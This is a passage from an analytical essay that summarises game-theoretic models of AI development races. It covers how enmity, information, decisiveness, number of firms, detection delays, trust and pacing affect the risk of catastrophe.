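Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster to 0, so D doesn't appear explicitly in their model. But e depends on D, because e measures how bad losing is compared with ruin. Rescaling the payoffs of the running example so that ruin is worth 0 and a win is worth 1 gives e = V/(V + D), or about 0.05. (The cost I doesn't affect this if both teams have already spent it.) With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is then as follows.

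| Size of the catastrophe, D | Enmity | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1000 | 0.048 | 0% | 36% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0% | 34% | 0.5% |

The size of the catastrophe matters here because a team can improve its chance of winning only by making its own AI more dangerous. Tan's cancellation effect applies when leading and following carry equal risk, and in this model they don't. But if losing is as bad as ruin, e stays at 1 no matter how large D is, and the teams are as reckless as they would be with no catastrophe.

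When each team knows only its own capability, the risk stays above a third however large the catastrophe is. A weak team wins only if its rival is weaker still, and a weaker rival would be even less careful. The team therefore prefers winning with a dangerous system to losing to that rival. This result depends on the team with the highest score always winning. In the more general model of *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, where luck also affects who wins, states with almost no enmity choose complete safety.

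### Whether it helps to know a rival's position

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing, and with high enmity they do worst when everyone knows everything. They called this a curse of too much information. The later paper shows that the second finding depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in score produces a win. It replaces the rule that the highest score wins with

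chance that team 1 wins = e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the scores, e is here the mathematical constant, and m is the decisiveness. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they cut fewer corners on safety if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger and public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Greater decisiveness itself usually raises the risk.

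The development of the atomic bomb fits this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was secretly spending heavily on a bomb.

The paper's evidence on the effect of information is weaker. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American planners believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly, but in 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles and the United States had 40. The paper treats this as a race with private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. It treats the space race as one with public information, in which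 a state that knows it is close behind hurries. But Sputnik went up in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, so it is hard to say whether the Americans were reacting to the boast or to Sputnik.

Unlike these models, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) lets a laboratory decide what its rival learns by choosing whether to publish evidence that a capability is dangerous. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders patch the software, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had built a model able to find the flaws.

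In Ding's model, a rival speeds up if a warning makes it think that the laboratory is probably advanced but still possible to catch. Advanced laboratories lose more when this happens, so they stay silent more often, and the rival takes their silence into account. Suppose that 60% of laboratories with evidence of danger are advanced, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory has at least a 50% chance of being advanced. Suppose also that an advanced laboratory loses 2 when the rival speeds up and a less advanced one loses 1. If issuing a warning is worth 2 to a laboratory, not counting the burden of reporting, Ding's formulas imply that the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. A subsidy that raises this value to 3 produces 50% more warnings, but the rival then speeds up after three quarters of them.

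Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident, even after counting the rival's response, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would harm it too. This is because the laboratory wouldn't issue a warning that it expected to make an accident more likely. A subsidy weakens this safeguard by giving the laboratory another reason to warn.

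### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team gives up points for safety, whereas a real company gives up computing power and researchers that could have made it faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm a limited stock of such resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI.

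They find that if more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does. To see where the extra pressure to speed up comes from, suppose that each firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A monopolist that speeds up has no rivals to take wins from. If one of two equal firms speeds up a little, half of the wins produced by its extra effort would otherwise have gone to its rival, and it would have won the other half anyway. With ten equal firms, 90% would otherwise have gone to rivals.

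Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. The running example can show how such a size arises, although the numbers are not theirs. Suppose that p is 0.99 and that N equal firms have already paid their costs. Each has a 1/N chance of the prize but suffers any catastrophe in full, so the arrival of AGI is worth

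pV/N − (1 − p)D = 49.5/N − 10

to each of them. With two firms this is 14.75, with four it is about 2.4, and with ten it is about −5. The critical size here lies between four and five firms, and it would be smaller if extra competition also lowered p.

Ten such firms would all be better off if AGI never arrived, but a firm that dropped out would still face the catastrophe. Dziuda, who co-created the model, told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This closely resembles Tan's suicide region, except that the number of competitors can put firms in it.

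### Why more resources can help or hurt

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely below the critical size and more likely above it.

One way to understand the reversal is to separate two effects of going faster. A firm that speeds up is more likely to beat its rivals, and it brings forward the day when somebody reaches AGI. When there are few firms, they look forward to that day, so impatience gives them a second reason to hurry, but when there are many, they dread it and have a reason to go slowly because they want to postpone it.

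Extra resources make firms both less impatient for AGI and less inclined to dread it, because it will arrive soon whatever they do. Suppose that AGI arrives at a constant hazard rate and that the discount rate is 5%. If the expected wait is 20 years, doubling the speed raises the present value of AGI's arrival from 50% of its full value to 67%. If the expected wait is two years, doubling the speed raises the present value only from 91% to 95%. Two well-funded firms still want to beat each other, but they are less impatient than two poorly funded ones and can spend more on safety. Ten well-funded firms have less to gain from delaying an arrival they dread, so they concentrate on beating their rivals.

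A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with very few firms. But applying this result would require knowing whether an industry is above or below the critical size. That depends on how likely doom is and how bad it would be, and experts disagree enormously about both.

### The most reckless player

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Tan, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead assumes that every player ends up with a working technology. Each player chooses a level x, with higher levels meaning looser restrictions. If the least restricted technology reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers the catastrophe. F(x) is the probability that the critical level is at or below x.

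If there is no catastrophe, the players compete, and looser restrictions make a player more likely to win. A player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α. If one of two players is 10% looser, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% when α is 30. A catastrophe is worth −1, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth π, which may differ between players. With V = 50 and D = 1000, π is 0.05.

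Polborn first shows that in any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all choose the same level of restrictions, however much they differ in their fear of the catastrophe. If one player were stricter than another, it could loosen its restrictions slightly without adding any risk, because the loosest player already determines the risk. Loosening would make it more likely to win, so it would do so.

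The second result is that the most reckless player, the one with the highest π, determines which common levels can last. Suppose everyone is at the same level. A player gains nothing by tightening alone, so the only temptation is to loosen. Loosening would add the same risk of catastrophe and raise the chance of winning by the same amount whoever did it, so the players differ only in how much they value that increase. The level can therefore last if and only if loosening doesn't tempt the player who values winning most.

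Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a player that holds back alone gets no protection. D cancels in Tan's model for the same reason. Polborn argues that players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium available. If F rises in proportion to x, two equal players then face the following chance of catastrophe.

| Size of the catastrophe, D | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
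| 1000 | 3.5% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 3.6% |

A catastrophe ten times as large makes the players much more careful, but a contest ten times as responsive to strength cancels the whole effect. The more cautious player's extra fear of catastrophe does not change the risk. If one player puts D at 10,000 and the other at 1000, the risk with α = 3 is 3.5%, the same as if both put it at 1000.

Polborn's main historical example is the fear that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending human life, which amounts to a π of zero. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million. In Polborn's model, a less worried rival could have made Compton's caution useless even if he had kept to his first view.

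Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two players, provided that nobody values winning more than they fear the catastrophe. With more players, one that relaxes safety slightly is less likely to beat all the others, while the catastrophe is just as bad for it. In the running example with α = 3, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 3.5% with two players, 2.3% with five and 1.3% with ten. However, the formula only rules out gains from relaxing safety slightly. With many players, a large change can benefit a player even when a small one doesn't. Ruling out gains from large changes as well raises the risk to 2.5% with five players and 1.8% with ten, so two players are still the worst case here, but by less.

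This seems to contradict the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn. It also seems to contradict Gan, who finds that each AI company races harder when there are more companies. The models differ in how much of the danger one developer controls. In Gan's, each of ten equal companies produces a tenth of the industry's hazard, so one that slows down removes only a small part of it. In Polborn's, a player that goes beyond the common level is responsible for all the added risk, however many others there are. Neither assumption fits every danger. Ten laboratories handling the same virus could each have a separate accident, whereas ten companies using nearly the same AI design might all be safe up to the same unknown point.

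### What a single choice leaves out

Players choose their precautions once in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Polborn's, and neither model includes time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score wins, and payoffs don't depend on whether it finishes in two years or twenty, so the model can't be used to value a year's delay. A team also can't become safer by waiting, because it can gain safety only by accepting a lower score. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, states can deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks, or wait until they have.

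Players who make a single simultaneous choice also cannot respond to each other, as players did in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han when they reacted to their opponent's last move. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that could convincingly commit to moving slowly would lead its competitors to slow down too, but only if they learned of the commitment before choosing their own speed. Similarly, a firm that hopes its rival will stop when it does needs the rival to see what it has done, which is harder when new capabilities stay hidden for a time, as Fudenberg and Koh assume.

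## Agreeing to stop for good

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* keep their existing business if they stop developing, so each has something to protect. Fudenberg and Koh ask how far the firms will take the technology before both stop.

The two firms start at the same technology level and develop at the same constant speed. A firm's level is the number of years it has spent developing. Stopping is permanent, so a firm that stops after three years stays at level 3. Each firm earns a profit of π a year, which rises with its own level and falls with its rival's.

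The hazard rate of disaster, λ, depends only on the level of the more advanced firm, and it drops to zero once both firms have stopped. In effect, disaster strikes when the technology crosses some unknown level, so the risk comes only from advancing it further. If one firm stops and the other continues, both still face the risk of disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits.

### When the last firm stops

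Suppose that one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to follow. Let g be the rate at which further development would raise its profit, so that g = 0.3 means 30% a year. If the firm stops now, it earns π every year from then on, which is worth π/r at a discount rate of r. If it first develops for a short time dt, that value grows by a fraction g dt, but the firm loses all of it with probability λ dt. The net gain is

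(π/r)(g − λ)dt.

The firm should therefore keep developing while g exceeds λ and stop once it doesn't. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the firm keeps earning its profit while it develops.

Fudenberg and Koh make two assumptions about g. The first is that g − λ falls as a firm pulls further ahead of a stopped rival, so there is a single best level at which to stop. The second is that g is at least as high against a more advanced rival as against a less advanced one, which makes sense if a firm with a close competitor has more customers left to win.

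### The ceiling and the floor

Now suppose that both firms are still developing and that each sees immediately if the other stops. A firm that always assumes its rival will stay at the level they have both reached is too optimistic, because the rival will actually keep advancing and take some of its profit. The *ceiling* is the first level at which even this firm would stop, that is, the first at which g ≤ λ when the two firms are tied.

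The technology never passes the ceiling in any equilibrium. The proof begins with a firm that reaches the ceiling after its rival has stopped at or before that point. The firm's g is at most what it would be against a rival at the ceiling, and that value is at most λ, so the firm stops immediately.

Suppose next that both firms are still developing at the ceiling and that, in some equilibrium, at least one of them goes further. If that firm stopped at the ceiling instead, its rival would see this and, by the first step, stop too, so the firm would keep its current profit with no further risk. If the firm continues, it can do no better than it would by advancing past a rival frozen at the ceiling, since the real rival will be at least as advanced and the danger will last at least as long. The first step showed that the firm would rather stop even if its rival were frozen. The firm would therefore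 gain by stopping, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

The same reasoning holds with more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and follow.

The *floor* is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left level zero. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. The last firm to stop faces a rival at level zero or above, so it has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist and won't stop below the floor. The firms also can't stop at the same time below the floor, because each would gain by continuing a little longer once the other had stopped.

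One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a *score contest*, puts numbers on both limits. The value of the market to a firm grows at a rate β with the firm's own level, and a firm at level x₁ with a rival at x₂ gets a share e^(γx₁)/(e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂)) of it. A higher γ means that customers switch more readily to the better product. The hazard is λ₀e^(κt). When the firms are level, g = β + γ/2, so the ceiling is

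(1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀].

If its rival is at level zero, a firm can raise its profit at the rate g = β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1), and the floor is the point where g equals the hazard. Suppose β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4. At the start, g is 80% a year and the hazard is 20%. The two become equal after about three and a half years.

| Stopping point | Level | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
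| Best common date for the two firms | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

With these numbers, a firm that stops first does better the later it stops, up to the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms then stop together at the ceiling in every equilibrium. So even rational firms that can see everything accept a 78% chance of ruin before they stop.

If the firms could commit to stopping on the same date, they would choose the date in the first row. When both advance, each firm's share stays at one half and its profits grow only at the rate β, or 30% a year. The other 50 percentage points of each firm's apparent gain would have to be taken from its rival, which neither firm can do if both keep advancing.

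If customers switch more readily, the firms may stop at different times. With γ = 2, there is an equilibrium in which one firm stops at about 3.9 and the other at about 4.2, both below a ceiling of 4.7. The first firm stops early because a rival that is ahead has less to gain from going further and so stops sooner.

### What a greater danger does

A higher initial hazard lowers both limits. If λ₀ doubles to 0.4, the ceiling falls to 1.73 and the floor to 0.94. In this example, the chance of a disaster before the ceiling also falls, from 78% to 63%, because the firms stop much sooner. If λ₀ is 0.8, both limits are zero and the firms never start.

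Suppose, as an extension of the model, that a disaster would also cost each firm's owners D, on top of their future profits. Going on for a short time then puts π/r + D at risk instead of π/r, and the last firm stops once

g ≤ λ(1 + rD/π).

A D as large as the value of the business has the same effect as doubling the hazard. A larger catastrophe should therefore make these firms stop sooner. D doesn't cancel out, because a firm at the ceiling can end the danger by stopping, knowing that its rival will follow.

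This assumes the danger ends when development does, which may be too hopeful for AI. Gan, for example, counts the risk from having a model in use as well as the risk from building a better one. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at its highest level after both firms stop. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from rising further, and the firm in the ceiling calculation stops when g ≤ λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A severe but constant hazard gives it no reason to stop. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every level raises the ceiling, because firms that already expect to be ruined have little left to lose. In the score contest, g is 0.8 and λ′/(r + λ) never reaches 0.4, so there is no ceiling.

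The ceiling also changes if each firm that is still developing adds to the danger. When one firm stops, the hazard falls, and continuing becomes safer for its rival. The ceiling then depends on the hazard that one firm creates alone, because that is the hazard the rival considers when deciding whether to stop too. If one firm creates half the hazard of two, the ceiling in the example rises from 3.47 to 5.2.

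### Conflict and coordination

Below the ceiling, the two firms' interests conflict, since each would go on even if it knew that the other had stopped for good. Above it, each would stop if the other did. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin suggests that the AI industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In this model, those incentives would be a good reason for pessimism below the ceiling. Above it, the firms want the same outcome, and whether they reach it depends on what each knows about the other.

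### When news of a stop travels slowly

A company can announce that it has stopped, but its rival may not believe the announcement until it has better evidence. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let the news arrive after a random delay. A firm detects that its rival has stopped at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. They assume the news is always true, which favors the firms, because real evidence of a halt could be mistaken or faked.

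During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses customers to its rival, which keeps advancing, and the danger of a disaster continues. Two quantities determine whether stopping is worthwhile. The *race value* is the payoff a firm expects if both race forever. The *stop value* is the payoff it expects if it stops now and its rival races on until the news arrives.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate both for a case in which a firm's profit grows at a rate a for each year of its own development and shrinks at a rate b for each year of its rival's. Let a = 0.5, b = 0.25, r = 0.1 and the hazard be constant at λ = 1 per year. The paper's charts use these parameters, which break its stated condition that r > a − b, but the values below are still finite. Since λ is greater than a, the firms are past the ceiling from the start, and each would stop at once if it knew that the other had stopped.

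In multiples of current yearly profit, stopping together is worth 1/r = 10. The race value is

1/(r + λ − a + b) = 1.18.

If the rival never found out, stopping would be worth 1/(r + λ + b) = 0.74, which is less than racing. By itself, stopping doesn't make the firm any safer. All its value comes from the chance that the rival will notice in time and stop too. The full stop value is

0.74 + ω(10 − 0.74)/(ω + r + λ + b).

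| Average delay | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 1 week | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The stop value equals the race value when ω = ra/(λ − a + b), which here means an average delay of 15 years. With slower news, racing forever is an equilibrium that makes disaster certain, but in other equilibria both firms stop. With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

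Stopping first can be worthwhile even if the rival takes fifteen years on average to find out and disaster is expected in about one. With a delay that long, the rival would find out before the disaster only about 6% of the time, but racing is worth so little that a 6% chance of saving the business is enough. By the same formula, the average delay can be as long as 35 years if the hazard is 2 a year, but only seven years if it is 0.6. A more dangerous technology therefore makes it easier to justify stopping first, as long as the rival can be relied on to respond.

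The last column of the table shows a new temptation. Each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first, because it can advance while its rival stands still. Economists call this a *war of attrition*, in which both sides lose by holding out and each hopes the other will give in.

This waiting is short if news is fast. The advantage of stopping second is roughly proportional to the delay, while each firm loses a large part of its value for every year that both hold out, so a short delay gives them little reason to hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most a constant multiple of the average delay, or close to it. With these numbers, their bound is about five months when news takes a week and 15 days when it takes a day. It gives no limit if news takes longer than about 20 days, but it is a worst case over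 all equilibria, so the actual overshoot may be much smaller.

### Doubts about the rival

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop in response. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. They call such a firm irrational, though a firm convinced that the technology was safe would behave the same way. *Trust* is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational, and ℓ is that probability expressed as odds, so trust of 50% means ℓ = 1.

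Two rational firms can stop in two ways, and these need different amounts of trust.

A firm might stop first, without knowing what its rival will do. A rational rival will follow when the news arrives, and the other kind never will. Stopping first is better than racing forever if

ℓ ≥ (race value − 0.74)/(stop value − race value).

The firms might instead both stop on a known date. If the rival is rational, this is worth 10. But each firm could secretly carry on, wait for proof that the other has stopped, and only then stop itself. This protects it against a rival that never stops, and if the rival is rational, it gets the value of stopping second. Stopping on the date is therefore better only if

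ℓ ≥ (race value − 0.74)/(10 − value of stopping second).

The numerators are the same, because in both cases the firm risks stopping next to a rival that never will. (The second condition holds if ω is at least b. With slower news, the best way to cheat is to stop slightly late, and the trust required stays at its level for ω = b.)

With an average delay of two years, the two conditions divide trust into three zones.

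- **Low trust, below 8.7%.** In every equilibrium neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust, from 8.7% to 17.4%.** There is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together at once and another in which they race forever.
- **High trust, above 17.4%.** Stopping together is still an equilibrium, and racing forever is not. The chance that two rational firms never stop is at most the square of the ratio between the threshold odds and ℓ. At 50% trust, this is about 4%.

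The limit in the high zone is a square because both firms have to hold out for the race to continue forever. If one firm were very likely to hold out, the other would conclude that its silent rival was probably rational and only waiting for news. The firm that drew this conclusion would then gain by stopping first.

Faster news affects the two ways of stopping differently.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
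|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5.2% |

A firm that stops first wants its rival to find out quickly, so it needs less trust when news travels faster. But if the firms agree to stop on the same date, faster news makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that secretly carries on will soon learn whether its rival has stopped. The firms therefore need more trust to stop together.

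Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes four years to arrive, the firms can stop together. Once the delay falls below about 2.3 years, each would rather wait for proof, and they race until catastrophe in every equilibrium. When it falls below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. But the recovery is gradual, and even with a delay of one month, two rational firms could have up to a 38% chance of never stopping. At these short delays, firms that do stop do so one after the other instead of together.

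Trust of 8% is extreme, but the reversal doesn't require it. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the formulas give the same pattern for firms with 37.5% trust. They can stop together if news takes four years to arrive, can't stop at all if it takes two and a half, and can begin stopping one after the other if it takes less than two. An inspection system that sped up detection a little could therefore do harm that a much faster one would avoid.

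Doubt is most harmful when it is mistaken. If either firm really is the kind that never stops, a disaster will happen whatever the other does. If trust of 8% were accurate, both firms would be rational less than 1% of the time, so the speed of the news would hardly change the overall risk. The speed matters much more when both firms would be willing to stop but each wrongly thinks the other wouldn't.

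Trust is also harder when stopping is permanent, because a firm that stops can't start again if it finds its rival still racing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the ceiling would no longer hold, but the threat of resuming the race might persuade both to stop well below it. In their other paper, they let firms change speed at any time and work out when such a threat is enough.

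## Slowing down until safety catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can slow down, pause and start again whenever they like. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (the fastest development possible). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so two years at half speed add as much as one year at full speed and one year paused.

The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the hazard never falls as the firm moves further beyond the threshold. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when both firms stop for good. Here, if they pause after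 the leading firm has passed the threshold, the danger lasts until safety catches up.

In this model, pacing, which Amodei and others called for in 2026, means that firms develop at speed g, so that the more advanced firm stays on the threshold.

A firm with capability A_i whose rival has capability A_j earns a profit of e^(αA_i − βA_j). The firm's own progress raises this profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance at the same pace.

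### Three ranges of risk

Suppose both firms start on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and they are never in danger. At a discount rate of r, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times their current profit. If they race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but they keep moving further past the threshold. Let R be the value of racing as a multiple of current profit.

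The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly R:

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as the firms pass the threshold, the effective hazard is that level. If the hazard builds up gradually, the effective hazard is an average over the whole race, weighted toward the early part.

Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and safety stand now, and not on how anyone behaved earlier. They compare racing at all times with a plan that leads to pacing. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on two cutoffs:

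- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and none keeps the firms pacing for good;
- from there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the net reduction in each firm's growth rate when both slow down. Slowing from full speed to g lowers a firm's growth rate by (1 − g)α, but the rival's slowdown raises it by (1 − g)β. If the effective hazard is less than this cutoff, either firm would gain by abandoning pacing and racing forever, even if its rival started racing at the same moment.

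A firm that slows down alone gets nothing in return, so it loses the full (1 − g)α, which is the upper cutoff. Above this cutoff, a firm on the threshold with a small lead would gain by pacing for a while, even against a rival that always races. While the firm is ahead, its own position determines the danger, and its time on the threshold is safe. Always racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

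Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough to justify slowing down together but not alone.

### What slowing alone is worth

Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is 30 years, firms discount the future at 10% a year and their profits grow by about 3% a year when both race.

In the fourth column of the table, a leader starts on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. It paces until the rival catches up, and then it races too.

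| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone, then races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.379 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 | Pacing |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would much rather pace than race. But a leader that slows down alone gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. It gains a short safe period but loses its lead, and the firms then race anyway.

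If the rival instead stops racing when it catches up and paces from then on, the leader's slowdown is worth 0.370, which is more than racing is worth. Until the rival catches up, the leader does the same thing and earns the same profit in both cases, so the whole difference between 0.340 and 0.370 comes from what the rival does afterward.

A firm with no lead gains even less by slowing down alone, because its rival moves ahead at once and determines the danger for both. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, a firm that paces forever next to a racing rival gets a payoff of 0.256. It faces the same risk of disaster as if it had raced, but has a smaller business.

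### Why the leader waits

Under the plan that leads to pacing, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader waits. The follower can race without adding danger because the hazard in this model depends only on the more advanced firm. When the two are level, neither has a lead to protect and both can pace. This differs from the earlier argument for pausing from behind, in which the laggard dropped out so that the leader could slow down.

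A leader that waits gives up its advantage, so it waits only if the advantage is small. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that a leader on the threshold waits if its lead is less than about 0.29, the point at which it earns 2.4 times as much as its rival. At a hazard of 0.6, it waits only if it earns less than about 14% more than its rival. A leader with a bigger advantage races forever. Above the upper cutoff, however, a leader on the threshold waits whatever the size of its lead.

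Whether firms slow down also depends on how far ahead of safety they are. Suppose the two firms are level but already past the threshold, again with a constant hazard of 0.9. To become safe, they have to pause completely until safety catches up, and they are in danger throughout. Pausing is better than racing only if they are less than about 0.06 past the threshold, in which case the pause lasts up to 0.12 units of time and carries up to an 11% chance of disaster. Firms further past the threshold race, even though they would have been willing to pace if they had started on it.

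A greater hazard can make firms more willing to pause, even when it is too late to pause safely. If the hazard is 5 instead of 0.9, they are willing to pause from as far as 0.17 past the threshold. A pause from there would end in disaster 82% of the time, but racing would be worse.

A leader may also race a little longer before it waits. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, the first steps past the threshold carry little risk, and the leader can use them to enlarge its business before pausing. If the hazard is constant, the first steps are as risky as later ones, so the leader either waits at once or never waits.

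### Faster safety progress and more patient firms

Faster safety progress favors pacing because firms that grow only as fast as safety allows then give up less growth. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9. Raising the rate of safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8. The hazard is then above both, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. If g falls to 0.05 instead, the cutoffs rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium because the hazard is below both.

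Faster safety progress also has an opposing effect: it makes a race less dangerous, because racing firms pull ahead of safety more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first, provided that each further step past the threshold adds no more hazard than the one before.

But faster safety progress doesn't always end racing. Suppose the hazard is κ times the distance past the threshold. With g = 0.5, racing is an equilibrium for any κ up to about 7.5. If safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing is still an equilibrium for any κ up to 4.

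Patience also favors pacing, as long as the hazard grows with distance. The worst danger then comes late in the race, and a patient firm gives it more weight. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect which equilibria exist.

So far, g has been a fixed number that neither firm can change, which is a big simplification. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory that reaches a ceiling on its monthly risk slows down and moves the freed computing power into safety research, so slowing down also speeds up safety. Supporters of racing, by contrast, believe that safety research needs the most advanced systems. If they are right, g would fall whenever the firms slowed down.

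Gan's model of competing AI companies is less encouraging about faster safety progress. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, three racing companies raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they had kept the share at 50%. Gan's companies choose their shares only once, so they can't reward or punish each other's restraint, and better safety mostly lowers the risk of moving faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and pacing removes the danger entirely.

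### Retaliation by racing

Firms that remember the past can make threats. Under a *grim trigger*, both firms pace until either one stops pacing, and then both race forever.

Such a threat works only if the firms would carry it out. They would if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races, even if both would prefer that neither raced. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under this condition, permanent pacing from the threshold is possible exactly when it is worth at least as much as racing. They prove this for a much wider class of profit functions than the exponential one.

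With exponential profits, this condition is the same as the lower cutoff, so the threat of an endless race doesn't let firms pace at any level of danger where they couldn't before. A firm can always race, so no punishment can leave it with less than it would get by racing. An endless race already holds it to that minimum, so if that threat doesn't deter a firm, no other credible threat would.

The more forgiving plan, in which the follower catches up and both then return to pacing, works over the same range. It seems better in practice, because under a grim trigger a single mistaken accusation would start a race that never ends.

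Cooperation between the firms can reduce safety. If the sum of the discount rate and the hazard is less than α, then in some cases between the two cutoffs firms can earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One races past the threshold while the other waits. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own is coming, and both accept an avoidable risk of disaster.

Firms have some protection from disaster even without an agreement. A firm that pauses can count on its rival's wish to survive, because the rival now determines the danger and would lose its profits too. Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The bound requires that r exceeds α and that safety advances at more than half of top speed.

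### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has seen immediately when its rival speeds up. But AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than anything they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suppose that a new capability stays hidden from the rival for a fixed lag, L, until the firm deploys it. The capability earns money and creates danger only once it is deployed.

A firm that secretly starts racing now has a lag of L before its rival reacts. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps permanently because the rival can go no faster. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as a race from a level start. The value of cheating rises with the lag, and at a lag of about 0.61 it reaches 0.400, the value of pacing.

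| Hazard past the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Cheater's gain in profit by the time the rival's faster models are out |
|---|---|---|
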